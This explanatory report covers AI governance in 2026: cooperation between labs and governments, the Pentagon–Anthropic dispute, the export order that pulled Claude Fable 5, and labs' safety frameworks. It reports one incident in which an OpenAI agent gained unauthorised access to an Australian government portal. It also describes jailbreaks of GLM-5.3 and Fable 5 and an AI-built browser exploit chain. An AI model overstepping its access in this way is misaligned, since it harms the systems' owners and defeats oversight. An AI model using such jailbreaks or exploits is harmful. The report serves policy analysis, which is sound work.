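# Can AI labs and governments keep cooperating, and what remains if global coordination on AI fails?

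## Who would have to cooperate, and on what?

Cooperation on AI risk means attempts by AI companies and governments to agree on how to develop, test and release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A small number of companies, called AI labs, train these systems. The most important here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) on the Chinese side.

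Training a frontier model takes compute, which means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Compute is hard to hide because it is bulky and expensive, and a frontier data centre can draw a gigawatt of power. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and copying them costs almost nothing. Most leading labs keep their weights private and let customers use the model only through an interface the lab controls. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Much of what governments can and cannot agree on depends on the fact that inspectors can count data centres but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

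Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, but since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, which causes confusion. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the usage to emails, speeches and job titles. The Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

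### Three relationships

Labs deal with other labs, labs deal with governments, and governments deal with each other. The interests differ in each case.

Labs compete for the same customers, staff and investors, but an accident at one of them would cause trouble for all of them. A government has legal power over the labs in its country, but the labs know more about the technology. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, points out that private companies hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Among governments, the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. The middle powers, such as the UK, France, India, Japan and Canada, have some AI capacity or leverage but no leading lab. Wilkinson and colleagues find that these states' worry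 about losing access to frontier technology has made them less keen on strict rules.

Trouble in one relationship spreads to the others. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight of frontier AI, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, objected publicly. The White House told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. This account comes from 李 (Li Jia), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by the American outlet The Information.

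Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers police themselves. The labs hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. So a dispute between companies left the government without its regulator, and the same split affects the replacement, because the planners do not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of evaluations.

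### Why anyone wants cooperation

The plainest reason to cooperate is that the harms cross borders. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, gave Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but users had not yet received. The model worked backwards from each fix to the flaw behind it, then built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this worked against six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and with no human input. It did not work against Chrome. The test ran offline and harmed nobody, but it used a Chinese lab's model against an American browser with more than 200 million users around the world.

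AI accidents also cross borders. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, an article on a small news site, that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics in June 2026. Mills also reports that the incident led to Australia's plan for binding safety duties on frontier developers. Australia has no frontier lab of its own, so its rules will have to apply to companies abroad.

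The other reason has to do with racing. Testing a model takes time, and a bad result takes more, because someone then has to fix the fault. The lab that waits pays for the delay in lost customers and lost ground, while everyone, its rivals included, shares the benefit of an accident that never happens. A developer that fears being overtaken therefore has reason to cut testing short, even if it would happily test for longer provided the others did the same. (Formal models of racing show when this reasoning holds and when it does not.)

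In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within five months Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about their comparison with Anthropic's own models, which withstood the same attacks. However, the US testing centre made its own assessment and also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models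 for cyber capability. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a head start of some months, but Anthropic could not make it longer because another company decided when to publish a similar model.

### Who holds the frontier and the chips

At the end of 2026, American companies have the most capable AI models. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November, beating the previous high of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The American lead is larger in revenue than in scores. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI; six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of that.

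Computing power is also concentrated. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has been installed in the United States and about 10% in China.

No single country controls the supply chain behind those chips, but the United States and its partners control the steps that are hardest to replace. American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory. Washington uses this position to restrict the sale of advanced chips to China through export controls. It is still issuing rules to close loopholes in them. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) covers one issued in November.

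AI servers are probably still reaching China despite the export controls. Chinese trade data show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia's data show only $0.6 billion for the same trade. Stewart says the mismatch is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. China also has more to lose than the United States if chip supplies are interrupted. Of every $1,000 that Chinese buyers spend on final goods and services, $15.20 goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States. That estimate covers all semiconductors, not just AI chips.

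### How far behind the others are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the same measurements help show both how far China trails the United States and how soon anyone with enough hardware can run models as capable as those only a few labs could run before.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to do so. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days at its release and DeepSeek-R1 by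 130, so the lag shows no steady trend.

In cybersecurity the distance looks longer. In October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months before. On Epoch AI's cyber index it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leaders had moved on to 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart caution, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had found a gap of four to seven months in July for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That estimate is in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

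The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from around May 2026, put the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public tests because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, or because the questions get into the training data. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap between the two countries at around 3%, which is a difference in performance and cannot be converted into months. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it outscored every closed model but one on a different Artificial Analysis index.

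American labs lead Chinese labs by roughly three to seven months. The lead is about seven months on the skills that worry security officials most, and perhaps longer on tests nobody could prepare for. These estimates all compare released models, and any lab may have something better in private. A lead of roughly this size would mostly disappear if the American labs alone stopped for half a year while the Chinese labs kept their pace.

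The followers might not keep their pace, though. American labs complain that rivals distill their models by collecting the models' answers in bulk and training cheaper models on them. To the extent that the followers learn this way, a pause by the leaders would slow them too, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Distillation has also become a dispute between governments. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

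### A ladder of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a meeting to an inspectorate, and it helps to rank the forms by how much each party gives up.

The lowest level of cooperation is talking, as in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the US-China dialogue on AI that Washington announced in September 2026. A signed text can also belong at this level. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Such principles remain closer to talk than to a limit until someone attaches a test or a number to them.

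Labs give up more when they share information, because what they know about dangers is also commercially useful. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic let outsiders use its strongest hacking model so they could find weaknesses in their own software.

In joint testing, a lab lets outside examiners test its model. CAISSI already does some of this testing in the United States. The labs' planned standards authority would support outside tests before a model's release and accredit independent auditors. But 李 reports that the organisers have not decided whether the authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISSI.

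Under an agreed limit, the parties promise not to do something they could do. The usual proposal for AI is a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that even a ceiling below today's usual level would not stop progress, since better data and algorithms would keep improving models. No states have agreed to such a ceiling, but they have agreed to limits on weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans a whole class of weapons. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it but kept making the weapons in secret.

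That history explains the top rung, verified limits. Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke observes that no international body had ever gained so much control through a voluntary agreement, and attributes the states' consent to their strong belief in the danger. Some proposals for AI go further. Each signatory would hold a digital key to the others' AI data centres and could halt them by withholding it, though nobody has built such a system.

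### Three ways to fail

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues described American and Chinese discussions of global AI governance as at a standstill. They explained that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home if it wants to, while China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. On this account, the most demanding form of cooperation is missing, but a good deal of less demanding cooperation could still take place.

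An agreement that has no effect is harder to recognise, because the parties have still signed a document and often held a ceremony. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that most existing efforts stop at transparency, the classification of risks or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain the development of frontier capabilities. An agreement has an effect only if at least one party acts differently than it otherwise would have. A pledge to do what the signatories were already doing has no effect, even if all of them keep it.

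An agreement can also work for a time and then collapse. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after giving the required notice. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, though Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The missile treaty depended on two powers and ended when one of them left, whereas the NPT carried on with nearly all its other members. As long as only two countries are near the frontier, an AI agreement would break as easily as the missile treaty did, even if many countries signed it.

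## How have AI labs and governments worked together, and what has strained it?

Cooperation between labs and governments has gone furthest in the United States, where it grew out of ordinary contracts. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for classified work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and neither side disputes it.

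The government gets to use the strongest models early and get advice from the people who built them. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and it later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, soon began deploying the model.

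Labs earn revenue from working with governments, and security clearances give them access to secret information about threats. They also get some political cover, since it is harder to call a company reckless when officials have examined its model. Good relations matter even more to a company that is about to sell shares. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that open hostility with the Trump administration could have hindered Anthropic's stock-market listing.

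### The Pentagon dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over a new use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

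Anthropic's two limits were only written terms. The company cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing them. The two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military could use Claude. Hegseth argued that the military answers to the law and the president, and that no supplier should have a veto over its operations. Anthropic argued that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Both positions are reasonable, and a buyer and a seller who can't agree on terms usually part ways. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

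Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is indispensable.

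Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and others had begun cutting Anthropic off, and the agency that oversees America's nuclear weapons had issued stop-work orders. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

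Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record link that episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

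Some of this complaint is serious. Michael later testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander can't plan an operation that depends on calling a supplier for permission. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond those limits, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he didn't object to the use of Claude in the operation abroad. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

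Ending the relationship was difficult for both sides. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems. Anthropic told the court that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic earns enough to survive that, but a smaller lab that depended on the Pentagon might not have been able to refuse.

### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth used two supply-chain laws at once, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The two laws look alike but define supply-chain risk differently.

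| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What the conduct is | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotaging or "otherwise manipulating" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
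| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the designation | 8 April: judges leave it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, two votes to one |

In March Lin found that the measures looked like punishment for speech, which the First Amendment forbids. At the hearing the government's lawyers conceded that military contractors could keep using Claude for other work, which contradicted Hegseth's announcement. The federal purchasing agency restored Anthropic's products a week later.

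The appeals court in Washington declined in April to intervene in the same dispute while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict.

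By May the government had changed its emphasis. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well come up with new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). By the time of Lin's final ruling in August, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin held that the designation was unlawful retaliation, that Anthropic should have had a hearing beforehand, and that a law about sabotage by adversaries did not fit a supplier that argued openly over its terms. She did not order the Pentagon to keep buying from Anthropic.

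A week after that ruling, Michael said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The statement was less defiant than it sounded, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law requires no bad motive, and that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had shown that it cannot change or switch off a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't stay on old versions forever. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

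Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

The courts disagree less than the headlines suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and the two courts ruled on different actions. Lin ruled on orders that reached every agency and every military contractor, while the appeals court ruled on Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. They conflict, however, over why the Pentagon acted. The refused contract term certainly prompted the Pentagon's action, but it doesn't explain why the president also ordered agencies with no part in the dispute to drop Claude.

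The September ruling matters beyond Anthropic because every lab trains new versions of its models. On the majority's reading, any lab that insists on limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable could qualify as a supply-chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of contractors generally. CCIA, a technology trade group, is not a neutral source because it filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but Henderson had the same worry. Terms of use are one of the few ways a lab can limit dangerous uses of a model after selling access to it, and a lab that sells to the Pentagon now takes a legal risk by insisting on them.

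On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The June export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its strongest model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later the government forced Fable 5 off the market.

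The trigger came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had jailbroken the model, meaning they had found prompts that got it to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to withhold. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday afternoon the White House sent Anthropic a letter putting both models under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no immediate way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone, and Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

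The administration said it had no good alternative. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, relays this account and officials' claim that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute and said he hoped the model would return soon. An official told Axios that no other model then posed the same threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos. The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though the evidence for that is unclear and Anthropic said nobody had raised it with the company.

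According to Anthropic, the government overreacted to a minor finding and barely explained itself. A source close to the company said it had told officials about the planned release several times and nobody had objected. Then, on Friday at 1 p.m., officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that no lab could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

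These accounts are partly consistent. Officials and Anthropic agree that they talked at length on Friday, and Anthropic learned enough about Amazon's finding to dispute it. They differed mainly over how serious it was. The security expert Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only the kind of questions defenders ask when looking for flaws to fix. But Anthropic had given her the report, so her opinion is useful but not decisive. The form of the order is harder to defend than the decision to act, because it cut off close allies while leaving any American free to use the model, even though Americans could also misuse a dangerous cyber tool.

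The administration had firmer legal ground than in the Pentagon dispute. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks the administration was probably relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before.

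The government relented in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it relaxed the controls enough for Anthropic to bring Fable back worldwide. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would address the problem from June, when the two sides had no agreed way to tell a small flaw from a large one.

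The shutdown also damaged trust abroad. British hospitals had been using Fable, according to the MP Al Carns, and politicians in France and Britain took the episode as proof that their countries should not rely on AI that another government can switch off. Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who warned that labs might become less open with the government about their models. His concern is plausible, since telling officials about Fable in advance had not protected Anthropic. However, Anthropic came out of the dispute promising more access. Fear of the government may well lead labs to give officials access to more models but be more careful about what they volunteer.

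### A voluntary framework that nobody else can read

Ten days before the export order, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to make this kind of cooperation routine. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing before a release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the White House scrapped that draft in May after weeks of internal conflict, and that the order Trump signed was voluntary.

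Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA had 60 days to devise a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the head of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. A developer that takes part lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points to a clause that bars reading these provisions as authorising mandatory licensing.

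*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by their deadline in early August. They did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia are among the companies taking part, and only participants can see the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Meta is taking part even though it is likely to be absent from the labs' own standards authority at first.

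People who usually disagree about AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. It also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

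There is a case for keeping the test itself secret. Foreign governments could learn from a published test which attacks worry American officials most, and labs could train their models to look harmless on it. But those risks don't justify all the secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) observes that the order has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though the choice decides which companies get the strongest models early. It also objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges who meets it, with no outsider in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres already under contract to the Pentagon assess the standards independently, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take time and money, but it would add an independent check without making the test public.

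The framework is also narrow because it covers only cyberattacks. A lab could complete its process without the government learning anything about whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon or might escape its operators' control.

### Who does the testing?

The government has limited expertise of its own for judging AI models. In June, officials acted on a discovery by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models. In July, the government's lawyers argued in court that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers do test each new Claude model before using it, and that the government never explained why those tests were not enough. The government resorted to arguing that it had to rely on its trust in the company, which it would need less if it could rely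 on its own tests.

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious place to build that expertise, but the executive order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA. The White House is also tightening its control of the centre, and Reuters has reported that CAISSI officials are to move to the White House. The move could speed up decisions when a test finds something urgent, because the testers would be close to the people who decide. It could also make the centre's results less credible. A lab that has quarrelled with the White House will wonder whether the quarrel influenced a bad result, and others will wonder whether a lab on good terms with the White House got a good result through favouritism.

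Britain's AISI is in a weaker position because the leading labs it most needs to test are American. During 2026 labs were asked to withhold their models from AISI. The request was reversed, but a tester has trouble planning its work when it can lose access for reasons it doesn't control. While it lasted, the June export order would also have cut off AISI's access, because on its face it barred every foreign national, including British government scientists. Losing AISI would hurt the United States too, which would lose a second opinion from an institute outside American political disputes.

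### Does this amount to licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's approval to release a product, and the authority can punish a company that releases one without it. The American arrangement is not legally a licensing system. The executive order disclaims licensing, and a lab may decline to take part.

In practice, though, a lab with a very strong model has little choice. The June order showed that the government can take a model off the market within a day under existing powers. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. Another person told the outlet, "Companies will not screw with the White House," and called the export order a "de-facto licensing regime". Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already asked whether officials might use the early-access period to impose soft mandates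 or extract concessions.

The evidence for de facto licensing comes largely from one episode involving Anthropic, whose relations with the administration were unusually bad. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models in the autumn, so the system has not slowed releases in general. The claim is therefore right about models with exceptional cyber abilities but overstated for the rest. Even for the strongest models, the arrangement does not protect companies that follow the rules, which is what they value in a licence. Anthropic gave notice and heard no objection, but still lost its model after three days.

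In June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a process set out in statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would presumably say which models it covers, how long a review may take, what officials must show before they block a release, and where a company can appeal. It would also protect the public better, because it would bind every lab, regardless of whether the lab chose to cooperate or how well it got on with the president.

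Brown doubts that this would help much. She argues that any power to block AI models invites political favouritism and that Congress can't write a neutral version of it. The Pentagon dispute partly supports her. Hegseth acted under statutes both times, and the 2018 law gave Anthropic little protection because the judges deferred to the Pentagon on national security and accepted that it could exclude the company first and hear its objections later. But Anthropic won under the other law on nearly the same facts, largely because Congress had written "adversary" into that law's definition of the danger. So a statute can restrain officials if Congress defines the danger narrowly and courts are willing to check the evidence.

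Congress also takes years to amend a law, while labs now release new models every few weeks, so a threshold written into a statute in 2026 could be useless by 2027. A law could instead set the procedure and let an agency choose the threshold, but the agency would then need the technical staff that the government has struggled to provide.

An American review process covers only models subject to American law. US officials did not have 30 days to examine GLM-5.3 before the Chinese lab Zhipu released its weights, and an export order cannot undo that release.

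## Do AI labs keep their safety promises when rivals race ahead?

For dangers other than cyberattacks, American labs work mainly under rules they wrote themselves. A lab publishes these rules in a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the lab tests for and what it does when a model fails a test.

A framework starts with a danger threshold, such as a model being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The lab tests whether new models cross the threshold. If one does, or the lab can't rule it out, the lab has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights. If the safeguards aren't ready, it has to stop training or hold the model back. Without this requirement, a lab would lose nothing by finishing its safeguards late.

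Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic's policy worked roughly as intended at least once. In May 2025 the company switched on a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, and Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters.

The tests were the weaker part. Claude models began to pass the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a pass didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish.

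Anthropic has admitted to small lapses under its first policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. A change it made in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, matters more than these lapses. Anthropic narrowed the security standard, which it called a minor revision, so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

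GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. But a footnote in the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

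On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Reports have largely replaced the halt. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, explaining why it thinks their benefits justify the remaining danger. If that argument relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose similar risks, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the report. Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a model could double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has cut important material from the public report. Anthropic also publishes safety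 goals and grades its own progress, but doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful lab stops alone, the world may become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also argued that ambiguous test results make it hard to persuade others to act, that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that no company could meet the highest security levels alone. On the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

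These problems are real, but only some of them concern rivals. A lab with no competitors would still struggle with ambiguous tests. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it stopped while less careful labs went ahead. It therefore dropped its promise to halt before the promise had put it at a disadvantage, and nobody can know whether it would have kept it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises are worth much.

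Anthropic showed that it will give up money to keep some promises when it refused the Pentagon's terms in the same week. But a long pause would have meant losing its place at the frontier, which it values for more than the revenue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

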